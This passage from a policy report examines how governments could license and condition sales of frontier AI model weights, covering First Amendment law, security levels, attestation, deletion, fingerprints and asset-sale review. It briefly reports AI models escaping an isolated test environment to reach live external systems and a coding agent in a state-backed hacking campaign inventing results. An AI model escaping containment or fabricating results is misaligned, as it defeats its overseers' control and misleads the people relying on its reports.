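Rasser uses the same events to argue for a permanent agency. The order against Anthropic followed a warning from Amazon, and it remains unclear whether anyone independent had checked Amazon's claims. In March the Pentagon had also labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a disagreement over limits on the use of its models. Rasser argues that without an institution, decisions are open to the same influence that critics of an agency fear, though he doesn't claim that the order was retaliation. This is a good reply to people who would keep the present arrangements, but not to those who want the government to have no such power. An agency with published criteria would still have to decide whether it trusted a particular buyer, and political appointees could influence that decision.

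The last objection is that customers will move to open models that no government can switch off. The day after the June order, according to Lawfare, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 and advertised it as one that any company could download and run on its own hardware. A day later, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published an open model built on Alibaba's Qwen. At a summit that month, French President Emmanuel Macron warned that if the United States could switch off access overnight, American AI companies would suffer as well as their foreign customers.

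National Law Review reports that in mid-2026 Chinese models processed about 61 per cent of the text passing through OpenRouter, a service that sends users' requests to many models. The article describes a shift over eighteen months, so the figure doesn't measure the effect of the order. OpenRouter's users also chose a service that makes it easy to switch models, so they may not be typical of large companies that buy directly from a developer.

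Much of this case against approval rules is weaker for sales than for releases. Closed developers mainly sell access to their models, and their customers would lose nothing if an authority took three months to review a transfer of the weights. Private sales of frontier weights also seem to be rare, so a small staff might be able to review them. But these points depend on a narrow definition of a transfer. If developers also needed approval each time they put a model in another company's data centre, the rule could delay ordinary business and discourage them from serving customers abroad. An authority could avoid this by approving a hosting company once for many models.

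### Are model weights speech?

An American approval law could also face a challenge under the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which are rules that require permission before someone speaks. If weights are speech, requiring a licence to sell them could be a prior restraint.

How strictly a court would examine the law depends on whether model weights are speech and, if they are, what the law targets. If it targets a message, the government usually has to pass strict scrutiny, a difficult test that requires a compelling interest and a rule that restricts as little speech as possible. If it targets what the weights do and restricts speech only as a side effect, the government needs an important interest and a rule that fits that interest reasonably closely. If weights aren't speech, almost any rational safety reason would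 be enough.

Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, writes that people use source code to express ideas to each other, whereas weights mainly work as instructions for a machine. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* applies a similar distinction to a bill that would restrict the transmission of weights because of the dangerous capabilities they enable. Courts have repeatedly upheld such restrictions even for source code, which is far more expressive.

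A different essay in Lawfare takes the opposite view, arguing that large language models are models of expressive activity and therefore have a clear claim to count as pure speech, in which case laws restricting them would face strict scrutiny. The author concedes that this is contestable and that governments can regulate AI systems, but wants legislators to be precise about what they are regulating.

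The encryption cases of the 1990s don't settle the matter. In *Bernstein*, a student wanted to publish an encryption program, and the government required him to get an arms-export licence first. SAN recounts that a federal judge ruled code was speech, and that an appeals panel found the restrictions unconstitutional in 1999. The appeals court then withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but the government loosened its rules and the rehearing never took place. The case therefore produced no final appeal ruling, which helps explain why people disagree about what it established.

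Two other federal appeals courts did rule on computer code. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the court held that the First Amendment protects encryption source code. Because the export rules had changed, it sent the case back without deciding whether they were valid. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech, but it upheld an order against posting the program online because the order targeted what the program did rather than any idea it expressed.

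*Corley* is probably the better guide to a sale of weights. Birch wants the file so that it can run the model, and neither company can read ideas from its trillion numbers. Bernstein wanted other researchers to read and discuss his program, while Alder would be sending a trade secret to one customer under a confidentiality agreement. The sale would still have some First Amendment protection, which also covers private and paid speech. But these differences make a rule for sales easier to defend than a ban on publishing weights, and much easier to defend than a ban on research papers that explain how to build a model.

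The authority's reasons for refusing a sale also matter. Refusing because the model can write working attacks on power networks is a decision about function, while refusing because the authority dislikes the model's answers about politics is a decision about content and would probably lose in court. The Center for American Progress article warns that officials could secretly demand changes to a model's answers as a condition of release, and notes that Trump has already issued an executive order against "woke AI".

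A more recent precedent for the purchase of a whole company is the Supreme Court's January 2025 decision upholding a law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it banned in the United States. The court assumed that the First Amendment applied, used intermediate scrutiny and accepted the government's concern about the collection of Americans' data. On similar reasoning, courts could uphold a law restricting who may control an AI developer even if weights counted as speech, as long as the law aimed to protect security rather than restrict the opinions in the model's output.

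### Safeguards for a licensing rule

*A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any system for licensing them should include First Amendment protections anyway. This is a sensible precaution, because if Congress left out the protections and a court later decided that weights were speech, the government could lose the whole licensing system in the middle of a dangerous sale.

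The main precedent for such protections is *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 Supreme Court case about a state board that had to approve films before cinemas could show them. The Court struck the procedure down because it had too few safeguards. It required that the board either license a film or go to court within a short, fixed period, that the board prove in court that it could lawfully ban the film, and that a judge decide promptly.

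Some permit systems need fewer procedural safeguards. In 2002 the Supreme Court upheld Chicago's permit rules for large events in parks and didn't require the city to go to court over each refusal, because the rules didn't depend on what anyone planned to say. The city still needed clear standards that a court could apply. A licence for weights that depended only on capability and security might be treated the same way, but a legislator couldn't be sure in advance.

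A cautious law would therefore contain four protections, the first of which is clear standards. The law could list the only permitted reasons for refusal, such as a model's tested ability to help make biological weapons or a buyer's failure to meet a published security level. A broad test like the "public interest" standard for broadcast licences would be riskier. The Supreme Court accepted that standard in 1943 partly because radio frequencies are scarce, a reason that doesn't carry over to weights because they are easy to copy.

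The law would also need a deadline and a rule for what happens when officials miss it. OpenAI's blueprint would let the developer go ahead, which is dangerous for a sale that nobody can undo. Under *Certified Safe*, the developer would have to keep waiting, so the authority could block a sale by doing nothing. The *Freedman* approach avoids both problems. If the authority hasn't approved Alder's sale after, say, 60 days, it must go to a judge and explain why the ban should be extended.

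Companies need to be able to challenge a refusal in court, in practice as well as in theory. If Congress put the licensing system under the Export Control Reform Act, which has an exemption from ordinary court review, it should state that companies can bring such challenges. The judge would need to see classified evidence and trade secrets in private, and the company would need at least a summary of the case against it. Lutnick's letter to Anthropic gave no specific details of the security concern, so the company would have had little to respond to in court.

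The government should also have to justify a refusal. This protection conflicts most directly with the usual approval regulation, in which a company must prove that its product is safe before selling it. In a workable compromise, Alder would have to supply the model's test results and Birch would have to supply evidence about its security. If the authority still refused, it would have to prove to the judge that one of the listed reasons applied. That might be difficult for a new model whose dangers nobody has measured well, and the authority would have to allow the sale or persuade the judge that the uncertainty was reason enough to wait.

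## What conditions can an approval attach, and can they be checked?

An authority that is worried about a sale of weights can approve it on conditions instead of refusing it. For example, it can require Birch to meet a certain security level, or Alder to promise to delete its own copies. But a condition achieves little if nobody can check whether it has been met.

### RAND's security levels

Most authorities would first want a condition that Birch guard the weights well. In 2024, RAND published a scale of security levels (SLs) that many later authors have adopted. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, listed 38 ways to steal weights, and estimated which of these each of five classes of attacker could carry out. Each SL is the protection needed against one class, and includes the measures of the levels below it.

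| Level | Attackers it is meant to stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Access controls, multi-factor login, an access log |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making moderate or untargeted attempts | Weights kept only on servers, monitoring of every copy on the network, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Dedicated machines, restricted software for reaching the weights, two independent layers of security |
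| SL4 | Most ordinary operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, encryption during use, vetting of investors, four layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight layers |

RAND says that a system at SL1 to SL4 can "likely" stop its class of attacker, but that for SL5, the top level, one could only plausibly claim this. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) compares an SL5 attacker's operation to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion.

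RAND warns that its levels are "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime", so an authority would have to turn them into testable requirements. An average score would be misleading, because good network security doesn't make up for a bribable employee or a forgotten backup. The experts agreed much less about the higher levels. Some thought SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top state operation. A certificate that Birch meets SL4 would therefore be weaker evidence of protection than one for SL2.

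### What laboratories have reached

Frontier developers don't publish RAND ratings, so most evidence on their security comes from outsiders' estimates. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) wrote that no company met SL3. In *Security*, a May 2025 talk, Thiergart, who co-leads a cross-industry group working towards SL5, estimated that most frontier laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, though some were much lower. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 commentary, puts the frontier companies broadly at SL3, with a few measures closer to SL4.

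These estimates suggest improvement, but they come from different people with different information. They are consistent with Anthropic's May 2025 description of its new protections for weights as aimed at non-state attackers. Companies at this level still make mistakes. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an unauthorised group reportedly reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model in April 2026 through a contractor's access. An assessor should therefore examine a buyer's contractors too, even though using a model isn't the same as taking its weights.

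SL5 is not yet achievable. RAND called it impossible in 2024, and Thiergart and colleagues want laboratories to be able to adopt it by 2028 or 2029. Their draft would keep the weights in sealed-off parts of an isolated network, with connections too slow to carry the weights out. Large transfers, including a sale of the weights, would have to travel on encrypted drives. In the October 2026 update to its safety roadmap, Anthropic says it has built prototypes of isolated working environments to measure how much they slow its staff, but without matching physical security.

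If an authority demanded SL5 today, it would in effect be refusing the sale. SL3 is more realistic, but it isn't designed to stop foreign intelligence agencies. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary on the company's safety policy, reports that Anthropic names SL4 in its recommendations for the industry. A reasonable minimum would be that Birch matches Alder's security level, since otherwise the sale puts a copy of the weights where it is easier to steal. The authority could add a deadline for reaching SL4, but the deadline would have to be firmer than the industry's own plans. Anthropic says in its policy that its roadmap goals are "not hard commitments".

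If Birch rents its servers, the assessor also has to check the company that runs them, because the weights are at most as secure as that company. The forum post *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* uses this point to accuse Anthropic of breaking a promise. That accusation is an inference, not an established fact, but the point applies to any buyer that uses a cloud provider.

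### Keeping the key away from the buyer

Encryption could restrain Birch itself to some extent, whereas security levels only protect its copy from outsiders. Alder would encrypt the weights before delivery, and a third party, such as an escrow company or the authority, would hold the key. The third party would release the key only to approved machines, which would decrypt the weights inside the chip without exposing them to Birch's staff.

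Restricting a model to approved hardware is called model locking. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) includes it in a plan for halting dangerous training runs worldwide. The plan also includes offline licensing, in which a chip needs a signed licence to keep working. The paper acknowledges that some hardware mechanisms aren't ready to use.

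The key holder has to know what is running on a machine it can't see. It learns this through remote attestation, in which the chip sends a signed report:

1. The manufacturer builds a secret signing key into the chip and issues a certificate for it.
2. When the machine starts, the chip calculates a hash of the software it loads. This is a short code that comes out differently if anyone has changed the software.
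3. The key holder sends the chip a new random number.
4. The chip signs a report containing the hash and the random number, which shows that the report isn't an old one.
5. The key holder checks the signature against the certificate, and the hash against a list of approved software.
6. If both match, it sends the decryption key in a form that only this chip can open.

The result is good evidence that a particular chip loaded a particular program. If the approved program includes Alder's safety filters, the report also shows that Birch loaded them. Birch's fine-tuned versions would have to stay encrypted in the same way, or the first round of fine-tuning would produce an unlocked model.

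Attestation doesn't show what people use the model for, because an approved program can still answer a hostile request. Every software update also changes the program's hash, so somebody has to review each new version for as long as Birch uses the model.

The hardware has more serious limits. RAND's experts strongly agreed that confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted outside a protected part of the chip, was the right next step for protecting weights, but in mid-2024 RAND judged it not ready for production use. Thiergart and colleagues still find three gaps. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, some of the protection depends on the machine's ordinary processor instead of the AI chip. Commercial products have no way to stop approved operations from leaking data when they are combined, and their makers don't claim to protect against physical attack.

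The last gap matters most in a sale. A cloud customer worried about hackers can assume that the data centre's owner isn't taking the machines apart, but here the machines may belong to Birch, the party the lock is supposed to restrain. An authority could require a trusted third company to house them, but Birch would then have something closer to a hosted service than its own copy of the weights, and would probably pay less for it.

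Key custody also creates risks. If the key holder went bankrupt or lost the key, Birch could lose access to a model it had paid for. If Alder held the key, it could threaten to withhold it during a commercial dispute. The contract would need to name a backup holder and include a short list of permitted reasons for refusing the key.

A related technique tests whether a model's outputs come from a specific set of weights. Anthropic reports that it built a prototype to protect the integrity of its own systems and runs it on its live service. Adapted to a sale, the technique might show that Birch's public service still used the version that the authority had tested, but it would not detect a second copy that Birch ran in private.

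### Deleting the seller's copies

If Alder assigns all its rights, the authority may require it to delete the model so that the sale doesn't add a holder. Alder first lists every copy, including backups, compressed and fine-tuned versions, and snapshots saved during training. It then overwrites the files or destroys the drives. If it always stored the weights encrypted, it can instead destroy every copy of the key, which makes all the files unreadable.

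An inspector can test whether a particular machine is still storing a model by filling the machine's storage with random data and then asking for all of it back. If a machine with 100 terabytes of total storage correctly returns 100 terabytes of random data from that storage, it has no room left for a one-terabyte model. Sending the data over a 10-gigabit link takes about 22 hours.

The test gives strong evidence about that machine, but it can't rule out copies hidden elsewhere, such as on a drive in somebody's desk. Hidden copies are hardest to rule out at a company that kept poor records. Thiergart said in 2025 that some laboratories' weights were still on researchers' own hardware and laptops.

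How well an inspector can check Alder's list of copies therefore depends on what Alder did before it considered selling. RAND already recommends, at SL2, keeping all copies on a few monitored systems. If Alder has done this since it finished training, an inspector can use its logs to trace each copy and check it off, whereas a list started in the week of the sale would depend mostly on staff memory.

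Regulators address the remaining doubt by requiring a sworn statement of deletion. In 2021, the FTC ordered the photo-app company Everalbum to destroy the facial recognition models it had built with users' photos and confirm this in writing under penalty of perjury. Such a statement gives the signer a strong reason to check properly and makes a lie easier to punish if a copy turns up later, but it doesn't prove deletion.

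### Fingerprints

A fingerprint helps establish where a leaked copy came from. Before delivery, Alder makes small changes to the weights that are different for each recipient and hardly affect the model's performance. Another method is to train the model to give an unusual answer to a secret question. This can identify a copy even if investigators can only query it through someone else's service.

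Suppose a fingerprint has 40 marks, each with two possible settings. An unrelated file would match all 40 by chance about one time in a trillion, so a full match would be strong evidence that the leaked file came from Birch's copy. The match wouldn't show whether Birch sold the file, an employee took it, or a hacker stole it.

Later changes to a model can weaken the marks, as Tse and colleagues warned about open models, and a partial match is harder to interpret. Fingerprints are also useless until somebody finds the leaked copy, which may never happen if a thief runs it in private. Their main value is probably in deterring a buyer from passing the file on.

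Alder shouldn't be the only one who knows Birch's fingerprint, because Alder could then put it on another copy and blame Birch for a leak. An independent party could insert the fingerprint and keep the record. That party might also need a sealed reference copy for comparison, which conflicts with a promise that only Birch will hold the model. The authority would have to decide whether the reference copy or the promise mattered more.

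### Limits on resale and further training

The simplest resale condition is that Birch may not pass the weights to anyone without a new approval. The condition should also cover licences, hosting by other companies and a sale of Birch itself, since each can put the model under someone else's control. A condition in the approval is more useful than a promise in the sale contract, because normally only Alder could enforce the contract, and Alder may have gone out of business or lost interest.

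At closing, the authority can check that the documents contain the limit. Afterwards it can ask Birch for a list of every copy and compare it with storage and network logs. Birch produces both the list and the logs, so the comparison will catch carelessness more reliably than fraud. Key custody is more effective because a resold file would be useless on machines the key holder hadn't approved.

The authority might also ban distillation, because Birch could otherwise train and sell a close imitation without moving the original file. Investigators could look for resemblances between the two models, but they would struggle to prove copying if both were trained on similar data.

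One kind of limit on further training caps the computing power Birch may use, to keep Birch from making the model much more capable. Large training runs are fairly easy to notice. Belfield proposes that the biggest data centres send auditors anonymised usage reports, and describes a scheme in which auditors send challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that doesn't answer in time may be busy with an undeclared training run.

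The other kind forbids Birch to remove the model's safeguards, and a computing cap does almost nothing to enforce it. Suppose Alder used 3 × 10^26 operations to train the model and the authority caps further training at 1 per cent of that, or 3 × 10^24. Ten minutes of training on eight chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, would use about 2 × 10^18 operations, less than a millionth of the cap. No usage report would reveal so little training. The authority would have to test the version that Birch actually runs, and repeat the tests after every change.

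### Audits and responsible people

Most of these conditions depend on assessors being allowed to inspect. An audit right should let them see logs, interview staff and visit without warning, and it should also cover Birch's hosting company. RAND already expects outside reviews at SL2 and, at SL3, continual break-in attempts by testers the company hires.

Reviewers with access to private information can reach conclusions that the company under review doesn't welcome. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examined Anthropic's argument that its models posed a very low risk of catastrophe by automating research. METR, which evaluates AI models, had access to unpublished material and found that Anthropic's report didn't adequately support its conclusion. But Anthropic had volunteered the material. A buyer under suspicion might withhold it, so the authority needs the power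 to demand documents and to penalise a refusal.

A single audit can also miss gaps in a safeguard's coverage. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the classifiers Anthropic uses to block help with biological weapons didn't run on its human-feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. Roughly 50,000 people had access, and they generated about 133 million exchanges. If an inspector had asked during those eleven months whether Anthropic had such classifiers, the truthful answer would have been yes. An inspector would learn more by asking whether the classifiers run on every route to the model, and someone has to ask again whenever the company adds a route.

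Between audits, the authority depends on Birch to report problems. Anthropic (2026) proposes in its *Advanced AI Framework* that theft of a covered model's weights, or their unauthorised and malicious modification, should count as a critical safety incident. An approval could use this definition and require a buyer like Birch to report such incidents, which state laws probably don't. The definition would have to be extended to cover the removal of safeguards on the orders of Birch's own management, since that arguably wouldn't be unauthorised.

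An approval can also name the people responsible for meeting its conditions. US rules on dangerous pathogens already require each registered laboratory to have a responsible official, whom the government must approve. For Birch, one person might be responsible for the security of the weights and another for the model's safeguards, each with a deputy. At closing, the authority can check their experience and whether they have real power. RAND's description of SL4 includes a security team that other managers can't overrule for the sake of convenience.

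Naming a responsible person means there is someone to question and, if the law allows it, punish, but that person may not be competent or independent. Under the draft SL5 standard, a company's own chief security officer or site manager approves its secure facilities, which is convenient but means a buyer would assess itself. People also change jobs, so Birch should have to report a departure within days and stop changing the model if both posts are empty.

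An asset-only sale makes these posts harder to fill, because Alder keeps its staff. The authority could require Alder to lend Birch some of its engineers for six months, or to hand over its test results and a list of known weaknesses. The authority can verify that Birch received the documents, but only later tests will show whether Birch understood them.

### Checks at closing and afterwards

| Condition | What the authority can check at closing | What needs continuing supervision | What stays unproved |
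|---|---|---|---|
| Security level | An assessor's report on Birch and its host | New staff, software, contractors and attack methods | Whether the defences would stop a state |
| Key custody and locking | That Alder delivers only encrypted weights, and that the approved chips pass attestation | Software updates, key renewals, newly found flaws | Whether Birch has broken into its own hardware |
| Deletion by the seller | Inventory, wiped machines, sworn statement | Little, apart from investigating leaks | That no hidden copy exists |
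| Fingerprint | That the marks are present and independently recorded | Searching for leaked copies | Who leaked a copy, and whether private ones exist |
| Resale limit | The terms, and who owns Birch | Copies, hosting, changes in ownership | Secret transfers |
| Training limits | The terms, and the tested starting version | Computing use, and tests of each new version | Small, private changes |
| Named people | Identity, experience and authority | Departures and actual performance | Whether they will resist pressure |

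Deletion comes closest to needing only one check, but it is among the hardest conditions to prove. Nearly everything Birch promises requires supervision for as long as the model remains dangerous, so the authority needs a budget and technical staff for years after the sale. It could charge Birch for this work, as long as Birch couldn't choose its own inspector.

The wording of the conditions affects how well they last. Schuett and colleagues recommend that regulators of frontier AI start mainly with broad principles and close oversight, then move towards specific rules as they learn more. For a sale, a mixture of principles and rules seems better from the start. An inspector can confirm on the day that the seller followed a specific rule, such as delivering the weights only in encrypted form. A broad principle, such as keeping the weights secure against the attackers who are likely to want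 them, is harder to enforce but won't go out of date when attackers improve.

The authority could also let its approval expire every year unless Birch passes a new inspection. If a third party held the key, expiry would have an immediate effect because the third party could stop renewing Birch's access. If Birch already had the weights in usable form, the authority would have to rely on fines, court orders and the named officers' fear of personal consequences.

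## Should an asset-only sale face lighter review than the transfer of an organisation?

Whether a sale of weights alone deserves lighter review depends on which danger the authority wants to prevent. Whoever buys a company decides how carefully it builds more capable models. A sale of weights alone transfers everything the present model can do, but not the organisation that could build its successor. Existing laws, written before anyone was trading frontier weights, mostly apply stricter review to company purchases. The UK Act, for example, makes notification of asset sales voluntary.

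### What a company has besides its weights

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper, makes the most developed argument for focusing on organisations. It proposes applying safety rules to any company that spends, for example, more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development, instead of to any model that meets a technical criterion. The paper doesn't discuss sales or transfers, but much of its reasoning is relevant to them.

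Ball and Ramakrishnan list dangers that inspecting a model would not reveal. A developer may guard a valuable training method so poorly that a foreign adversary steals it, hire someone who sabotages its safety systems, or quietly abolish an internal body meant to restrain it. If Birch buys Alder, Birch becomes responsible for Alder's security, hiring and internal oversight, and may handle them worse. If Birch buys only a copy of the weights, Alder keeps its methods, staff and committees.

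Building the next model also depends on people. Google hired Character.AI's founders and licensed its technology in 2024. A year later, according to Futurism's *Billion-Dollar AI Company Gives Up on AGI*, the new chief executive said the company was moving away from building its own language models and relied more than ever on open ones, such as Meta's Llama. Training is expensive and Character.AI had little revenue, so the departures may explain only part of the change.

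The best reason to worry less about a buyer of bare weights than about a buyer of a whole company is that the first gets neither researchers nor chips. Even a laboratory with good researchers can lack computing power. Liang Wenfeng, who runs the Chinese developer DeepSeek, told investors that he needed 200,000 Huawei chips to train a frontier model but could get only 16,000, according to leaked comments in Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls*.

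But some buyers already have both. A rival laboratory that bought Alder's weights could study them, train them further and use them to generate training data for its own next model, without the usage limits that Alder puts on API customers. The sale would also speed up the rival's next model, though probably less than a takeover that included Alder's unpublished methods.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also compare AI companies to banks. They write that a failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe product risky overnight, while a drug maker normally can't make a pill more dangerous after it has left the factory. A model that Alder runs as a service resembles the bank's product. Alder's later conduct no longer affects a copy it has sold, as with the pill, but the buyer can alter that copy and decides who may use it. If safety depends mainly on the organisation that runs a model, a reviewer of a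 weights sale should look closely at the buyer.

### A new owner for the developer

Buying a company can change who controls a powerful developer. Once Birch owns Alder, it can replace the directors, cut the safety budget or order the release of a model that Alder's staff consider dangerous. Its control extends to every model Alder has now or builds later. Selling one model's weights leaves Alder's management in place, and Alder can still refuse to sell the next model.

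However, an asset sale can remove models from a company's oversight without changing its governance on paper. If Alder assigned all its models to Birch and kept only its offices and safety committee, the committee would have no models to supervise. Selling even one model puts it under the control of people Alder's directors can't dismiss. The case for lighter review is therefore much stronger when a developer sells a copy and stays in business than when it assigns all its models.

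### Ageing models and routine deals

Weights lose much of their competitive value within months, as open models catch up. Tse and colleagues recommend basing the precautions for an open release on how the model compares with the best closed models. A model that exceeds them would get the most intensive testing, an outside audit and continuous monitoring. One that matches them would get standard tests, and one well below them would get only a simplified evaluation and self-governance. If private sales used a similar scale, an authority could clear most old models quickly.

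An average lag can hide how a model performs on the one ability that worries a government, though. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) summarises British and American government tests of Kimi K3, an open model with 2.8 trillion parameters that the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched in July 2026. Kimi K3 completed an attack on a simulated corporate network in one of ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded in six or seven. Another test used 41 recent flaws in V8, which runs code in web browsers. Kimi K3 never managed the most severe attack, which lets the attacker run any code, whereas the most capable closed models managed it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

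A closed model sold that month could therefore have given its buyer much more hacking ability than any model available for download. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, which Woodward and Rogoyski treat as a caveat because ordinary customers get the models with safeguards on. For a sale of weights, testing without safeguards is the right comparison, since the buyer can remove them. Kimi K3's overall cyber score is less certain, because the testers estimated it from the V8 test alone.

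A model is just as outdated whether the buyer acquires only its weights or the whole company. Age is therefore a reason for lighter review of old models in any form of deal.

Another argument for light review is that developers may license and host models constantly. Suppose Alder kept four models in each of 15 data centres owned by other companies and replaced each model twice a year. It would make 120 transfers annually. If each one took an official two weeks to review, Alder alone would keep about five officials busy.

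Approving hosts in advance would reduce the work of reviewing each transfer. Belfield suggests monitoring licensed recipients to prevent copying, onward transfers and dangerous fine-tuning. A new delivery to a host already monitored this way might need little more than a notice. A first-time buyer of the same weights would still need a full review, even if its contract looked identical.

### What a buyer can do with the file alone

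One argument against lighter review is that the dangerous capability is in the weights themselves. The buyer can use them without the developer's help and can cheaply fine-tune away the safeguards.

A defender of lighter review could reply that doing serious harm with a model still takes skilled people. In a campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group used the company's coding agent against about 30 organisations. Woodward and Rogoyski write that the agent did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. However, only a few break-ins succeeded, and the agent invented results often enough that the operators had to check them.

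This reply is only partly convincing. The skilled people in that campaign were the attackers' own operators, not the engineers who had built the model, so leaving Alder's engineers out of a sale offers little protection. Users also don't all need the same skills. Tse and colleagues point out that one professional team can strip a model's safeguards and publish the altered version for ordinary users to download. A buyer's skills and intentions are still worth reviewing, but a reviewer can't assume the buyer is harmless because it acquired only a file.

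### Who guards the weights afterwards

An asset buyer may lack the security staff who would come with a whole company, and it may have few safety duties under American state laws.

Character.AI's bankruptcy is an example of how a company's staff and business can go to different companies. It filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, when it was losing $8 million to $9 million a month. Disney agreed to license its technology for $20 million and hire most of its staff, according to CNA's *US states seek children's data protections in Character.AI bankruptcy*. Another bidder, Smirks and Pangs, won the app and the continuing business for $24.7 million in cash. CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash* describes the bidder as a new company backed by the venture fund Octave, while Dent (2026), in *Character.AI reaches a deal to sell what's left of its brand*, calls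 it a "mystery company". The sales still needed a judge's approval, with a hearing scheduled for 7 December.

State attorneys general wanted any buyer to protect users' chat histories and improve the safety features. Archer (2026) reports in *State AGs Urge Judge To Reject Character.AI IP Sale* that they also asked the judge to halt the sale to Disney, saying that Disney had secured it before the bankruptcy began. Smirks and Pangs won't receive the accounts or data of users under 18. The states' objections mainly concerned children, personal data and the bidding, rather than whether a buyer could keep a dangerous model secure. Character.AI had also moved away from building its own models by then, so the case doesn't show how a court would treat frontier weights. But a failing frontier developer could break up in the same way.

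However, buying the whole company guarantees only that the security team comes with it at first. Birch can dismiss the team the next day, or its members can resign. An asset buyer may also be more careful than the seller. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that any organisation can practise containment (keeping a model within set limits) without owning a frontier model. Developers sometimes fail at it. In July 2026, several OpenAI models got out of a test environment that the company believed was isolated and reached Hugging Face's live systems.

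A reviewer therefore needs to know who will guard the weights after the deal. The legal form gives a rough indication, but the reviewer can ask the parties directly.

### How many copies the seller can sell

Alder can sell copies of the same weights to many buyers, whereas the owners of a company give it up when they sell it. An authority that judged each sale of weights separately could miss how the risk builds up. If, as before, each holder has an independent 5 per cent chance of a theft each year, a second holder raises the chance of at least one theft by 4.75 percentage points, to 9.75 per cent. A tenth holder raises it by only about 3 points, to about 40 per cent. The tenth holder would therefore look like the safest addition, although the total risk would by then be about eight times what it was with one holder. The authority would have to limit the total risk as well as examine each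 sale.

The problem is worst for copies and ordinary licences, because they add another holder of the weights, while an assignment of all rights need not. Developers would also most like to see copies and ordinary licences exempted.

### Splitting a deal to get the lighter review

If asset sales faced lighter review, companies would have a reason to restructure takeovers as asset sales, as they already appear to do to avoid merger review. Google and Character.AI considered an outright purchase in 2024 but concluded that regulators were unlikely to allow it, according to an unnamed source in OODA Loop's *Struggling AI Startups Look for a Bailout from Big Tech* (2024). They agreed on a licence and hiring deal instead.

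Nvidia's deal with the chip designer Groq was much larger, at about $17 billion or $20 billion depending on the report, according to National Law Review's *Nvidia-Groq AI Deal*. The Spokesman-Review's *Nvidia’s $20 billion Groq deal queried by Warren, Blumenthal* reports that most of Groq's software engineers and hardware designers joined Nvidia, and that Groq didn't file the agreement for antitrust review. Nvidia says it bought only a non-exclusive licence and hired some engineers, and that Groq remains an independent business.

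The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia used its licensing deal with Groq to avoid scrutiny, according to The Indian Express' *US regulators are investigating Nvidia's licensing deal with Groq*. The department has reached no conclusion, and the newspaper's sources expect a fine at most. A fine might deter other companies from evading merger review, but one paid months after a sale wouldn't recover weights from a careless buyer.

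In August 2026, Nvidia agreed to pay the AI developer Poolside $6 billion for a licence and to hire 109 of its staff. Accounts differ on what Nvidia licensed. *Nvidia pays $6bn for Poolside's model factory* (Dina, 2026) describes it as software for building models, whereas *Nvidia Reportedly Strikes $7B Licensing And Investment Deal With AI Startup Poolside* (Asianet Newsable) says it was AI models. A reviewer would need to know which, because a licence for model-building software needn't include any weights.

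Companies also have ordinary reasons to license technology. Groq still sells cloud services, and in August it announced that it was raising $350 million. Courts and regulators can also look past the form of a deal. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect that some developers might split their spending among several companies to stay below a threshold, but they argue that banking and labour law already have tests for treating companies under common control as one, and that with so few frontier developers, attempts at evasion would be obvious.

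Those tests suit a corporate group that splits itself up. They are less helpful when two independent companies sign a licence and a set of employment contracts, because the companies have no common owner. To catch such deals, a law could add up everything that passes between the same parties within, say, two years.

### Four invented transactions

The four deals below are invented illustrations. All the parties are American, and Alder is initially the only holder of its models.

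- Bank sale: Alder sells a copy of an outdated model to a regulated bank with strong computer security. Open models match it in every dangerous ability that testers have measured.
- Start-up sale: Alder sells a copy of its best current weights to a company founded last month, with 12 employees and rented servers. No open model comes close to its hacking ability.
- Laboratory merger: Alder merges with another well-guarded frontier laboratory. Both keep their security teams, and the weights stay on the same servers.
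- Licence with hiring: Birch, a large and well-guarded company, takes a non-exclusive licence to Alder's best current weights and hires 80 of its 100 staff. Alder carries on with its own copy.

The table ranks them by legal form and then by four risk factors. A 1 means the closest review, and an equals sign means a tie.

| Ranked by | Bank sale | Start-up sale | Laboratory merger | Licence with hiring |
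|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal form | 3= | 3= | 1 | 2 |
| Capability beyond open models | 4 | 1= | 1= | 1= |
| Recipient's security, weakest first | 2= | 1 | 2= | 2= |
| Independent holders left, most first | 1= | 1= | 4 | 1= |
| Change of control | 3= | 3= | 1 | 2 |
| Four risk factors combined | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 |

The ranking by legal form is correct only if the authority considers the hiring. If the authority looked only at the licence, the deal with Birch would drop to the bottom with the two sales.

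The last row ranks the deals by the four risk factors in the order shown, using each factor to break any ties left by those above it. The bank sale comes last because of capability, the start-up sale comes first because of security, and the licence with hiring comes above the merger because of the number of holders.

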